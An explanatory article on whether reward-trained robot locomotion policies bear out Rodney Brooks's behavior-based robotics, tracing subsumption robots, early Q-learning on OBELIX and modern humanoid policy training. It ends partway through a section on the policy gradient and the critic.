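# Deep reinforcement learning policies as a test of Rodney Brooks's behavior-based robotics

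## What did Brooks claim, and how can a trained policy test it?

Behavior-based robotics builds robots from modules that each connect sensing to action and produce a whole activity, such as avoiding obstacles or following a wall. The robots have no central planner or world model. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the approach starting in late 1984 with a series of small mobile robots that roamed the offices and machine rooms of his laboratory. He offered it as a rival to the approach artificial intelligence researchers had taken since the late 1960s, in which a robot first builds a description of its surroundings and then reasons about what to do.

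Many robots now walk, run and grasp using neural networks that engineers train by trial and error to score well on a formula they have written. Many of these networks work with no planner anywhere in the program. This seems to vindicate Brooks, but one could equally say that the goal and the optimization have moved from the robot into its training, since the formula expresses what the engineers want and training searches for behavior that maximizes it. Brooks made several claims, and the trained networks may support some of them and contradict others.

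### The robots Brooks opposed

When Brooks began, most researchers split a mobile robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution systems, according to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998). The sensing system turned raw sonar or camera data into a model of the world, which the planner then used. Brooks's *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) called this scheme sense-model-plan-act. Planning here means choosing an action by forming possible courses of action and evaluating their predicted results.

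The standard example is Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, whose influential period ran from 1969 to 1972. An operator typed a goal on a teletype. A black-and-white television camera sent images to an off-board computer, which converted them into statements of symbolic logic and merged these with an existing description of the rooms. A planning program, STRIPS, searched that description for a sequence of actions, and other software broke each action into small routines that ran in a tight loop with a bump sensor and the wheel odometry. Shakey could drive from room to room, steer around large painted blocks, or push them to a chosen place. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks attributed this success to the rooms, which had evenly colored walls, careful lighting, and dark baseboards that gave the camera a clean line between wall and floor. The builders had also painted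 each face of a block a different color to make its edges visible.

Robots in this tradition were also slow. One pass through the cycle could take one to five minutes or more. Most of the computing time went into perception and model-building, with relatively little left for planning and acting, so Brooks's complaint applied to the world model at least as much as to the planner. The robots' environments also rarely changed. During some Shakey experiments, a person would secretly move a block, usually once in a run of many hours, and the robot might detect the change later if it affected the task.

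### Subsumption, layer by layer

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided a robot's control system into levels of competence rather than into sensing, modeling and planning. The lowest three levels are avoiding contact with objects, wandering without hitting things, and heading for distant places that look reachable. An engineer builds a complete controller for the lowest level, debugs it thoroughly, and never alters it again. The engineer then adds the next level as a new layer that can read the data inside the layer below and override some of it. Brooks called this the subsumption architecture.

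Each layer consists of simple finite state machines, devices that change from one state to another when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Brooks never needed as many as sixteen states for a module. The machines run in parallel, share no memory, and send one another short messages over fixed wires. A higher layer can take control by inhibiting a machine's output, which blocks its messages for a set time, or by suppressing an input, which replaces the usual message with the higher layer's own.

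Allen, the first robot to run this way, was about 17 inches across and had a ring of twelve sonar sensors. A separate computer simulated the layers and sent the robot commands by radio.

The lowest layer kept Allen from touching things. One module turned the sonar readings into a map of obstacles around the robot. Another treated each obstacle as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of distance, and added the forces together. If the total passed a threshold, a third module made the robot turn and move away. A collision module independently stopped forward motion whenever something lay directly ahead. With only this layer running, Allen found an open space and stayed there until somebody approached, and two people could herd it through a doorway.

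The next layer made Allen wander. Every ten seconds or so it generated a new heading, and a module named Avoid combined that heading with the repulsion from below. The resulting direction of travel was roughly

$$\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{h} - k\sum_i \frac{\hat{\mathbf{r}}_i}{r_i^{2}}$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the desired heading, $r_i$ the distance to obstacle $i$, $\hat{\mathbf{r}}_i$ the direction toward it, and $k$ a constant that sets the strength of the repulsion. Avoid's command suppressed the plain retreat command of the lowest layer, while the collision reflex went on working as before.

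The top layer made Allen explore. When the robot had been idle for a few seconds, one module blocked the wandering and started a search for a corridor of free space. Brooks intended this search to use stereo vision, but in 1986 it used a sonar routine instead. The search produced an angle to turn and a distance to travel. A module named Pathplan used these to send headings to Avoid, and tracked the robot's actual motion until it came near the target. Avoid could adjust each heading along the way, so the robot detoured around people who stepped in front of it. Sonar errors sometimes placed the target behind a wall. The pull of the target and the push of the wall then nearly cancelled, the robot stopped, and its idleness triggered a new search without any module diagnosing the error.

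### Herbert, which looked as if it planned

Jonathan Connell, a member of Brooks's group, programmed the robot Herbert to wander around offices, find soda cans, and bring one back to where it had started. Herbert had no planner and no map, although the task seems to require both. Its designers decided that it should hold no internal state for longer than three seconds and that its behavior-producing modules should not send each other messages. Each module read the sensors and issued commands, and a fixed priority scheme settled conflicts over the motors.

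Herbert's modules coordinated by sensing changes in the robot and its surroundings. A laser-based can finder drove the base until the arm faced a can, but it sent no signal to the arm. Instead, the arm modules monitored the wheels and began to search when the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, and the arm then retracted. Brooks (1990) pointed out in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that a person could hand Herbert a can and it would carry on as though it had found the can itself, because nothing in the program depended on how the can had got there.

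The robot navigated by rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left". It used the gap between its fingers to tell whether it was holding a can, and switched from the outbound rules to the homebound ones when it was. This let the robot retrace its path without storing it, with the can serving as the memory that it was time to go home.

Herbert provides good but limited evidence. Brooks reported some tens of trials of finding cans, over 100 successful pickups, many hours of navigation, and one final demonstration in which the robot did everything together. Longer runs were limited because the robot's chips tended to work loose within about fifteen minutes. Brooks concluded that observers readily credit a system with more internal structure than it has, because Herbert seemed to plan paths and build maps when it did neither. The demonstration establishes this, but it establishes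 less about where the robot's competence came from. Brooks says that careful design of the rules let the robot retrace its path with reasonable reliability, and whoever designed them had to think through the building, the doors and the route. Some of the planning had therefore happened before anyone switched the robot on. The same issue arises with trained networks, which require far more work before deployment.

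### Separating the claims

Brooks drew a number of conclusions from these machines, and evidence about a trained network can support one while telling against its neighbor.

Brooks held that a robot can act competently without any explicit representation of its goals or intentions. Such a representation is an identifiable internal state that stands for an outcome and steers behavior toward it. The robot Herbert had no such state for "be back at the start". Instead, its fingers switched on a set of rules.

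Brooks also argued that a robot does not need a central model of the world that other parts of the program can consult and change. His slogan was that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. The robot only has to sense it well and often enough. He thought complete internal models were both impossible to obtain and unnecessary.

Brooks also argued that engineers should add one activity at a time, building each new layer on layers that already work and testing the whole robot at every stage. He compared this to evolution, though he admitted the analogy was crude. His six-legged robot Genghis was built this way, starting with standing up and progressing to crossing rough ground.

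He also insisted on testing real robots in unmodified surroundings. With a physical robot, researchers can't just assume that simulated perception is realistic enough, and they find that problems that look minor on paper are the hard ones. But he also used simulation himself, and at least at first he objected only to simulations that were too clean. In 1986 he ran Allen's layers on a simulated robot as well as the physical one, with errors of up to 5 percent in every turn and forward motion and with sonar beams that bounced off several walls. He wrote that anything less realistic leads to incorrect control algorithms.

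Brooks's approach is also laborious, because simple parts produce useful behavior together only if someone carefully designs their interactions. Brooks conceded that even careful design doesn't guarantee useful behavior in advance. He listed the automatic construction of behavior modules among the unsolved problems, and in 1991 nobody in his laboratory had yet got a robot to learn a new module. That year he also contrasted evolution, which generates variants and tests them, with human engineering, which he thought must reason its way to a design. Reinforcement learning fits poorly with his claim about engineering, because it is an engineering method that generates and tests.

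The remaining claim is about neural networks. In *Intelligence without Representation*, which he finished in 1987 and published in 1991, Brooks distinguished his work from that of the connectionists, who sought intelligence in networks of many uniform, richly connected units. They expected distributed representations, which are spread over many units, to arise in those networks on their own. "We harbor no such hopes," Brooks wrote, since he believed that representations were unnecessary and existed only in the eye of an observer. This is perhaps the easiest claim in his early papers to check today, because researchers can look for representations inside a trained network.

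### What complicates the test

Brooks's position was more qualified than his slogans suggest, and it changed over time. Allen, the first subsumption robot, had a module named Pathplan, which the 1986 paper calls a "higher level planner". Strictly, the module did not plan, because it steered the robot toward a single target without comparing alternative courses of action. But it held an angle and a distance until the robot arrived, and these values represented an outcome and guided behavior toward it. By the definition above, Allen therefore contained an explicit goal, though a very simple one. Brooks later argued that the layer that selected goals used the same kind of machinery as the layer that avoided obstacles, and that it was not a central system. That argument concerns the robot's architecture and does not show that it lacked an explicit goal.

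In his 1986 paper, Brooks also proposed higher levels that would build maps, plan routes, reason about objects, and formulate and carry out plans for changing the world. One of his starting assumptions was that a robot must model the world in three dimensions if it is to live among people.

By 1987 Brooks's tone had hardened. The historical review *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* reproduces a passage in which he described robots with no rules to select and no choices to make, because the state of the world largely determines what they do. Four years later he complained that critics had misread him. He still rejected explicit goals inside the machine, but he allowed partial models of the world where a particular task called for them. He also wrote that behavior-based systems can make predictions and have plans and goals, as long as these are not central, symbolic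 or "manipulable", meaning roughly that a separate process can rearrange them. His example was Toto, a robot with a map distributed over many small machines.

Brooks rejected explicit goals but still allowed for goals of some kind, and the two positions are hard to reconcile fully. The most charitable reading is that he objected to goals stored as data structures for a general-purpose reasoner to inspect, but not to goals that consist in activity somewhere in the control network. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, thinks there is a clear sense in which a robot like Allen does not represent its environment, although Allen's lowest layer did compute a momentary map of obstacles. People can agree on how such a robot is wired and still disagree about whether to call any part of it a representation.

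The 1991 concessions make Brooks's claim harder to test on neural networks. A network has no symbolic data structures unless somebody builds them in, and its information is usually spread over many units, so almost anything researchers find inside one could count as "neither central nor symbolic". If a trained network contained a distributed plan, Brooks could accept it under his 1991 position but not under the one he expressed in "We harbor no such hopes", so the result of a test depends on which position is being tested.

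### The modest claim and the strong one

Much of the disagreement is also about scope. The modest claim is that a great deal of competent behavior, perhaps most of what animals do and much of what people do, needs no explicit goals or central model. The strong claim extends this to all of intelligence.

Brooks held the strong version of the claim, writing that his approach could extend "to cover the whole story" without a reasoning system on top. Some colleagues suspected that he was overstating his case to pull the field in the right direction and that he privately accepted the need for such a system, but he denied this in print. He thought hybrid robots, with a symbolic planner above a reactive layer, would still run into the planner's limitations, only a little later. He also said the question was empirical and would be settled by which approach proved more successful.

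The modest claim had support even among Brooks's critics. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, a direct reply to Brooks, Kirsh (1991) granted that a startling amount of intelligent activity can go on without reasoning or thought if a creature's perception fits its tasks. But he objected that there is a limit to what a creature can do without concepts. The philosopher Andy Clark made a related point in 1999. He expected more evidence of internal representation as tasks become more "representation-hungry", that is, concerned with what is distant, abstract or non-existent. Unlike balancing on gravel, deciding today where to leave a tool that someone will need tomorrow is such a task, and no robot in Brooks's papers attempted anything like it.

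A walking robot with a trained network can therefore support the modest claim, but however well it walks, it provides little evidence for or against the strong one.

### What a trained policy is, and two ways to read it

A policy is the rule that turns what an agent senses (and remembers) into its next action. In the robots at issue the rule is usually a neural network, a large stack of simple arithmetic units whose output depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. The reward function is the formula that scores each moment of behavior during training, and engineers commonly write it as a weighted sum of reward terms, for example a bonus for matching a commanded speed and a penalty on motor torque. In symbols, training looks for weights $\theta$ that make

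$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

as large as it can, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many trials. In the usual arrangement the engineers then freeze the weights and copy the network onto the robot. The reward formula stays behind.

One can read the result as confirming Brooks's view. The policy turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second, and no part of the program holds a symbolic description of the room or compares possible futures. If the training is also model-free, meaning that nobody gave the network an explicit model that predicts the environment or built it around one, the policy closely resembles Allen's lower layers. On this reading, the finished policy would be a large collection of reactions, and saying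 that the robot "wants" something would be as misleading as it was for Herbert.

The opposing reading starts from the reward. Somebody wrote down an objective, and a powerful optimizer searched for a policy that achieves it. On this view, the behavior still comes entirely from goals and optimization, but they acted during training rather than while the policy runs. Long training could also favor policies that carry a model of the world, a representation of a target, or even a procedure for searching among options, because these help collect reward. We then couldn't infer what the weights compute from the absence of a planner in the engineers' code. Whatever the network computes, engineers optimize it as a single whole in simulation, which breaks several of Brooks's rules.

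The existence of a reward function is not enough to decide between these readings. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, whom Brooks counted among the founders of the new approach, programmed a robot named Flakey by writing goals for it in a high-level language. A compiler then turned these goals into a fixed circuit of logic gates and delays. Brooks reported, with apparent approval, their view that an observer can legitimately speak of the robot's goals even though it manipulates no symbols as it runs. If specifying goals at design time did not disqualify Flakey, specifying a reward at training time should not automatically disqualify a learned policy.

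Watching the robot will not settle the question either, since Herbert fooled people who watched it, but evidence from inside the network is more telling. Researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a chosen quantity, such as a target's location, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, in which researchers change the internal activity and check whether behavior changes as the hypothesis predicts. If changing one identifiable state sent a robot to a different destination, by a sensible route and from starting points it had never encountered in training, that would be strong evidence for an explicit goal. If repeated attempts found only quantities tied to the present moment, such as which foot is on the ground, Brooks's account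 would be more plausible, though failing to find an explicit goal would not prove that none exists.

Some carefully chosen behavioral tests can distinguish a policy that plans from one that only reacts. One test is to block a familiar route. A policy that plans should take an unfamiliar route on its first attempt, while a reactive one should repeat its old response until something in its surroundings changes its course, much as Brooks's robot Allen sat in front of a wall until a timer ran out. Another test is to allow more computing time before each action, which should help a policy that searches among options but not one that only reacts.

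Other claims need evidence about how engineers work. If a good gait appears only after engineers tune a long list of reward terms, Brooks was right that careful engineering is unavoidable, though it has moved from the wiring to the reward. If a bare reward for reaching a destination reliably produced the same gait, that would count against him. The strong claim depends on long tasks that seem to require internal representations, so the test is whether the most capable learned robots manage them with a policy alone or whether their builders keep adding a planner.

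## What happened when behavior-based robots were first trained with rewards?

Researchers from Brooks's laboratory introduced reward-based training to behavior-based robotics. By 1990 one of his walking robots was learning from positive and negative feedback, and that same year a former member of his group reported training a robot at IBM with an early form of today's reinforcement learning. The IBM robot was trained this way because writing a reward function is often much easier than programming every module by hand.

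### Genghis learns when to move its legs

The six-legged robot Genghis could already cross rough ground using a hand-written program. In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors*, Maes and Brooks (1990) gave the robot its leg movements but had it learn when to use them.

Their algorithm had no central learner. Each behavior on each leg tracked which other behaviors were active and what feedback followed. From this it estimated whether it was relevant, meaning that its activity correlated with positive feedback, and under which conditions it was reliable, meaning that positive feedback was most likely and negative feedback least likely. A switch on the robot's belly supplied the negative feedback. The robot also needed positive feedback, because if it were punished only for dropping its body, it could avoid punishment by standing still.

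After about 20 trials per leg over a minute or two, Genghis reliably settled into the alternating tripod gait, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing forward. Brooks described the gait as emerging slowly from chaotic flailing.

This fits Brooks's views well, because no module stored the tripod pattern and each behavior learned only its own conditions for acting. But the robot had little to discover. Maes and Brooks supplied the leg movements, the signals each behavior could monitor, and the feedback that defined success. Feedback also arrived at every step, so the robot never had to work out which of many earlier actions had led to a later success.

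The robot's body probably also helped. In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot*, Taylor applied the same algorithm to a simulated four-legged robot and found that it could not learn to walk without ever falling over. A six-legged robot can lift three legs and stay stable on the other three, but a four-legged robot that lifts even one must keep its weight over the other three. Taylor also built a physical robot but ran out of time to test the algorithm on it, so the evidence is only suggestive.

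### OBELIX learns to push boxes

Jonathan Connell, who had programmed the can-collecting robot Herbert, later built a robot named OBELIX with Sridhar Mahadevan at IBM. Maes and Brooks had kept Genghis's behaviors fixed and let the robot learn how to coordinate them. Mahadevan and Connell instead kept the coordination fixed and let OBELIX learn what to do within each behavior.

OBELIX was a round, three-wheeled robot, a foot across, whose task was to push empty cardboard cartons around a cluttered laboratory. It had eight sonar sensors, four facing forward and two on each side. Each sonar reported one bit for an object between 9 and 18 inches away and another for an object between 18 and 30 inches away. An infrared detector turned on a bit named BUMP when something was right against the front of the robot, and a bit named STUCK came on when the drive motor drew too much current. These 18 bits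 allow $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, different states. In each state the robot could take one of five actions: move forward, or turn left or right by 22 or 45 degrees.

The designers split the task into three behaviors and gave each its own reward and a condition for when it could take control. If several behaviors met their conditions at once, the one with the highest priority controlled the robot.

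| Behavior | When it can take control | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwedging (highest priority) | While the robot is stalled, and for 5 steps afterwards | +1 for getting free and moving forward | −3 for staying stalled |
| Pushing | While the robot is pushing a box, and for 5 steps afterwards | +1 for moving forward while still in contact | −3 for losing contact |
| Finding (lowest priority) | Always | +3 for a forward move that brings something within 18 inches of the central front sonars | −1 when those sonars detect nothing that close |

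The five extra steps gave the pushing behavior a chance to correct its mistake when the robot lost contact with the box. This happened easily, because a box tends to rotate unless the robot pushes through its center of drag. Mahadevan and Connell called the behaviors reactive because each chose its actions from current sensor readings alone, but the timer the designers built in gave the robot a short memory.

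The rewards were proxies for the task. A nearby wall triggers the front sonars just as a carton does, so the finding behavior could receive its +3 reward for approaching either. The designers relied on the other two behaviors to deal with the consequences. If the object did not move, the unwedging behavior took over.

### One step of Q-learning

OBELIX learned by Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins had published in 1989. The robot keeps a number $Q(x,a)$ for each state $x$ and action $a$, which estimates how much reward will follow if it takes that action there and acts well afterwards. After each action it observes the reward $r$ and the new state $y$, and adjusts the number:

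$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \beta\left(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(y,b) - Q(x,a)\right)$$

The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which adds the reward just received to the value of the best action $b$ in the new state. The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference each update corrects, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count less.

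Suppose OBELIX has a box centered in front of it and currently estimates the value of moving forward at 0.4. Take illustrative values of 0.5 for $\beta$ and 0.9 for $\gamma$. OBELIX moves forward, keeps contact and earns a reward of 1. If the best action in the next state has a value of 2, the better-informed estimate is $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$. This is 2.4 above the old estimate, so the new value is $0.4 + 0.5 \times 2.4 = 1.6$.

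Suppose the box has rotated to one side, and a small turn brings it back to the center without losing contact. The turn earns no reward, but it leads to a state whose best action is worth 1.6, so the turn's value rises from 0 to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 1.6 = 0.72$. Through repeated updates like this, the robot can learn to prefer an action that is rewarded only later, which Genghis's algorithm did not have to do.

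Such a robot is a borderline case, but by the definition used here it does not plan. It compares five actions by the expected reward of each, which resembles evaluating predicted results, but it never predicts the next state or strings actions together into a possible course. It also has no internal state that stands for "the box is against the wall", though it does store numbers that summarize where reward has come from in the past.

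OBELIX had five actions in each of 262,000 states, so it would have had to learn about 1.3 million numbers in a training run of only 2,000 steps. Mahadevan and Connell therefore applied each update to similar states as well. One of their two methods merged neighboring sonar bits to leave 9 bits in all, then compared two states by adding up weights for the bits that differed. BUMP and STUCK each had a weight of 5, near sonar bits 2, and all other bits 1. States shared updates if their total difference was 2 or less, so a state in which the robot was stuck never shared updates with one in which it was free. The other method clustered states using the robot's own experience, although the designers had to tune several thresholds to keep the clusters meaningful. With both methods, the robot took a random action 10 percent of the time so that it kept trying alternatives.

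### Three rewards against one

By the end of training, the learned behaviors performed close to or better than the hand-coded program, depending on the behavior. Finding boxes was one of the weaker cases. The clustering method finished with an average reward of 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 3, which is 29 percent of the way up, and the hand-coded program scored higher. A robot choosing actions at random also did well at unwedging, since thrashing around soon frees a robot from an obstacle. As with the learned behaviors, 10 percent of the hand-coded program's actions were random, which presumably lowered its scores somewhat.

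Mahadevan and Connell also trained a version with a single module that was always in control. It earned a reward of 1 whenever it pushed a box and 0 otherwise. Pushing a box meant that BUMP stayed on for two successive steps while the robot moved forward without getting stuck. This had been their original approach, which they called unsuccessful. The table gives the number of steps, out of 2,000, in which each version was pushing a box.

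| Method for sharing lessons between states | One undivided learner | Three behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 35 | 72 |
| Counting differing bits | 27 | 65 |

Dividing the task at least doubled the amount of pushing, though even the best version pushed a box less than 4 percent of the time. Mahadevan and Connell admitted that the totals were low and blamed this partly on sonar, which detects boxes poorly. A longer account, *Automatic programming of behavior based robots using reinforcement learning*, added simulator data and reached the same conclusion in favor of the behavior-based design.

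It is less clear what caused the improvement. The divided robot had a priority order and some memory, but it also received reward and punishment far more often. The undivided learner got no signal until it happened to push a box. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture*, Mahadevan and Connell named infrequent rewards as the reason learning is slow, and presented subsumption as a way to give each module its own simple reward. Testing an undivided learner with equally frequent rewards would have separated the two explanations. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that the combination of layers and frequent rewards helped, but not how much the layers contributed.

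### What Brooks made of learning in 1991

Brooks wrote in *Intelligence Without Reason* that the most successful recent learning methods for mobile robots used reinforcement learning algorithms such as Q-learning. His examples were Mahadevan and Connell's work and that of Leslie Kaelbling, who had trained a robot to move toward a bright light.

Brooks praised reinforcement learning but was much less enthusiastic about neural networks. Researchers had recently revived them with backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in a layered network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Brooks called it "inconvenient" for robots that act in the world. It learned slowly, and somebody usually had to tune the learning rate by hand. If the rate was too low, the network could get stuck on a poor solution, and if it was too high, the network might never settle. Networks also had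 no simple way to handle perception and action that unfold over time, so they needed a lot of extra machinery. Better methods and faster computers could remove these practical problems, and today's robot policies generally combine reinforcement learning with backpropagation.

Brooks divided what a robot might learn into four classes: representations of the world, the calibration of its sensors and motors, the ways its behaviors should interact, and new behavior modules. His laboratory had demonstrated the first three, but had failed to produce new modules using simulated evolution. OBELIX partly achieved this fourth kind of learning. It learned how to act within a module, but people still decided which modules it should have and when each applied.

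Brooks didn't think robots should have to learn everything. In *The Role of Learning in Autonomous Robots* (1991), he pointed out that engineers already know a great deal about a robot from designing it, and that the robot doesn't need to learn this itself. He thought learning without any prior knowledge would be very difficult for a real robot.

Brooks was most pessimistic about what he called synthesis, in which a system is given a task and automatically derives behavior that carries it out. He did not expect progress on this in the near future. He wanted a method whose success could be clearly demonstrated, by which he meant something like a guarantee that the robot will do the task under stated conditions. Modern reinforcement learning turns a formula for a task into working behavior, but the trained neural networks usually come with test results rather than such a guarantee. Brooks also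 gave no date for his prediction, so later success would not show that he was wrong about the near future.

### Matarić rewards progress

Rare rewards had hampered OBELIX's undivided learner, and the problem gets worse when several robots share a space, because each changes the situation for the others. Maja Matarić, who had programmed the map-building robot Toto in Brooks's laboratory, addressed this problem in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (1994) and in her doctoral thesis of the same year, *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, which Brooks supervised. Her robots learned to forage, searching for objects and bringing them back to a home area.

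The simplest way to reward foraging is to give a robot a single reward when it brings an object home. Matarić argued that such delayed rewards keep a robot from learning quickly, because it may do dozens of things between finding an object and delivering it, and the reward doesn't show which of them helped. She instead used several reward functions for different parts of the task and added what she called progress estimators, which immediately score a robot on whether it is getting closer to a particular goal. For example, when a robot is carrying an object home, a progress estimator could give it a positive score for moving closer to home and a negative score for moving away.

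Matarić expected frequent small scores to help for several reasons. They make learning less sensitive to an occasional sensor error. After a negative score, the robot drops a behavior that is getting nowhere and tries something else, instead of persisting or thrashing about. Frequent scores also make lucky accidents less misleading, such as when a robot reaches its goal while doing something inappropriate. She tested the approach on a group of four physical robots.

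Like Maes and Brooks, Matarić kept the learning problem small by supplying the behaviors in advance, so the robots only had to learn which one to use under which conditions. But her rewards contained much more information about how to do the task than the signal from a belly switch did. A designer who rewards a robot for approaching home while it carries an object has already decided that it should go home then, and that getting nearer is a good sign of success. Matarić put some of this knowledge into the rewards, whereas Connell had put knowledge of this kind into Herbert's navigation rules.

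### Purpose in the layers and in the rewards

Brooks co-wrote one of the first papers on training behavior-based robots with rewards, so the use of reward can't by itself count against him. These robots differed in how much of the designer's purpose had to be built into the reward. In OBELIX, the clearest example, the robot was rewarded for keeping contact with a box, but a fixed priority order determined that escaping from a wall mattered more than pushing. The division into modules made pushing a separate activity.

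Mahadevan and Connell hoped that a later robot would learn the priorities and the behaviors together. Pore and Aragon-Camarasa (2020), in *On Simple Reactive Neural Networks for Behaviour-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came fairly close with a robot that picks up an object and places it elsewhere. They trained separate small networks to approach, grasp and retract, then another policy to activate and inhibit them in the right sequence. But a developer still used knowledge of the task to divide it into those three behaviors.

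Most of the trained robots that prompted the question about Brooks go further and drop the division. A single network controls the whole activity and learns from a single reward function, which usually has many terms. This is broadly the same design as the undivided learner that pushed boxes for only 35 of 2,000 steps.

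## How is an end-to-end policy trained, and what does it compute on the robot?

OBELIX's undivided learner had only 2,000 steps of experience and was rarely rewarded. A modern walking policy is also undivided, but it can train on a million times as much experience and is scored at every step. Such policies have replaced much of the hand-written software for legged robots. Engineers used to coordinate each movement with separate algorithms based on simplified physics, for instance by treating a leg as an upside-down pendulum. Scott Kuindersma, until recently at Boston Dynamics, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that this kind of modeling has "just gone by the wayside". Better hardware also helped. Sangbae Kim of MIT recalled in the same article that people had tried reinforcement learning on robots before, but robots with conventional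 motors broke when the policy made mistakes. Springier electric motors largely solved that problem.

### A humanoid with 47 inputs

*Booster Gym* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides code that trains the Booster T1 humanoid robot to walk in any direction on command. The policy receives 47 numbers fifty times a second and moves 12 joints.

| Input | Numbers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
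| Commanded velocity: forward, sideways, turning | 3 | A person with a joystick |
| Gait clock | 2 | A timer in the software |
| Direction of gravity relative to the torso | 3 | Inertial sensor |
| Rotation rate of the torso | 3 | Inertial sensor |
| Joint angles | 12 | Motors |
| Joint speeds | 12 | Motors |
| The network's previous output | 12 | Software |

The robot has no camera image, map or position to work from. It does have a gait clock, which cycles at a stepping frequency the engineers choose, and training rewards the robot for lifting its feet in time with the clock. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) reports that another humanoid stepped at 1.91 Hz when its policy was set to 1.9 Hz. Genghis had to discover its tripod gait, whereas here the engineers supply the timing and the network learns movements that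 fit it.

These networks are small. For several robots, including the T1, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025), in *MuJoCo Playground*, used three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. With 47 inputs $o$ and 12 outputs $a$, such a network computes

$$h_1 = f(W_1 o + b_1),\quad h_2 = f(W_2 h_1 + b_2),\quad h_3 = f(W_3 h_2 + b_3),\quad a = W_4 h_3 + b_4$$

where the $W$s and $b$s are the weights, about 190,000 in all, and $f$ is a fixed curve that keeps the layers from collapsing into a single weighted sum.

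The 12 outputs are small angles. The software adds them to the joint angles of a default standing pose $q_0$ to get target angles, $q_{\text{des}} = q_0 + a$. A simple controller in each motor driver then turns the target into a torque:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{des}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the joint's current angle and $\dot q$ is its speed. The first term acts like a spring with stiffness $k_p$, pulling the joint toward its target. The second acts like a damper with strength $k_d$, resisting motion. This is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller. It runs faster than the network, and Wang and colleagues report that this makes the real robot more stable than when the network outputs torques directly.

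### Where "end-to-end" came from

The PD controller is a hand-designed stage between the network and the motors, so this policy is end-to-end only if a target angle counts as a motor command. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) had trained a more fully end-to-end policy, which turned camera images and joint readings into torques for the seven joints of a robot arm. Until then, researchers had usually trained only one component of a robot, which took its input from an existing vision system and often sent its output to a hand-designed controller. Levine and colleagues' robot screwed caps onto bottles, fitted blocks into a shape-sorting cube, hooked a toy hammer under a nail and hung coat hangers on a rack. Training vision and control together, rather than separately, made it more consistent and better at handling new arrangements.

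The network had only 92,000 parameters and was trained in stages rather than from a single reward signal. During training, the researchers placed objects in known positions, and a simple controller learned the task for each arrangement using those positions. The network then learned to reproduce the controllers' actions from camera images and the arm's joint readings alone. These two stages alternated so that the controllers adapted to what the network could do. The researchers had also pretrained the network's vision layers to predict object positions and built in a fixed step that reduced each image to a set of coordinates. "End-to-end" therefore described the finished network and the last phase of its training.

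Walking policies also rely on hand-designed components. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) call their policy for the four-legged Unitree Go1 end-to-end, although a separate hand-designed Kalman filter estimates the body's velocity. Brooks objected to central world models and planners, and neither a Kalman filter for the robot's own motion nor a PD controller is one of these.

### Practice in bulk

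Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise $J(\theta)$, the average discounted reward. It usually takes place in simulation, where one network controls thousands of copies of the robot at once. In *Around the World*, Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026) trained a policy for a 270-gram four-legged robot using 4,096 copies, each of which took 24 steps in each of 20,000 rounds. That comes to about 2 billion steps, or 15 months of continuous movement at 50 steps a second. Training took about eight hours on one graphics card.

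The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count during training. With Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's value of 0.99, a reward one second (50 steps) away counts for $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$ of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for only 0.08. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, found that 0.97 worked well for simple velocity tracking, which cuts the weight of a reward one second away to 0.22. Training with discount factors like these gives a policy little reason to prepare for anything more than a few seconds ahead, so we are unlikely to find long-range plans in these walkers.

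### The policy gradient and the critic

During training, each of the network's outputs is the center of a bell curve, and the simulated robot acts on a random draw from it. These random variations are the trials in trial and error. The policy-gradient formula converts their results into changes to the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\right]$$

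$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability density that the policy assigns to action $a_t$ given the inputs $o_t$. Shifting the weights along its gradient makes that action more likely. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected. Suppose the policy's distribution for one knee is centered on 0.2 and the random draw is 0.5. If the advantage is positive, the update moves the center toward 0.5 for similar inputs, and if it is negative, away from 0.5. The formula requires derivatives of the network but not of the physics, so training can treat the simulator as a black box.

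A second network, the critic, supplies the expectation. It estimates $V(s)$, the discounted reward still to come from state $s$. In its simplest form, the advantage is

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

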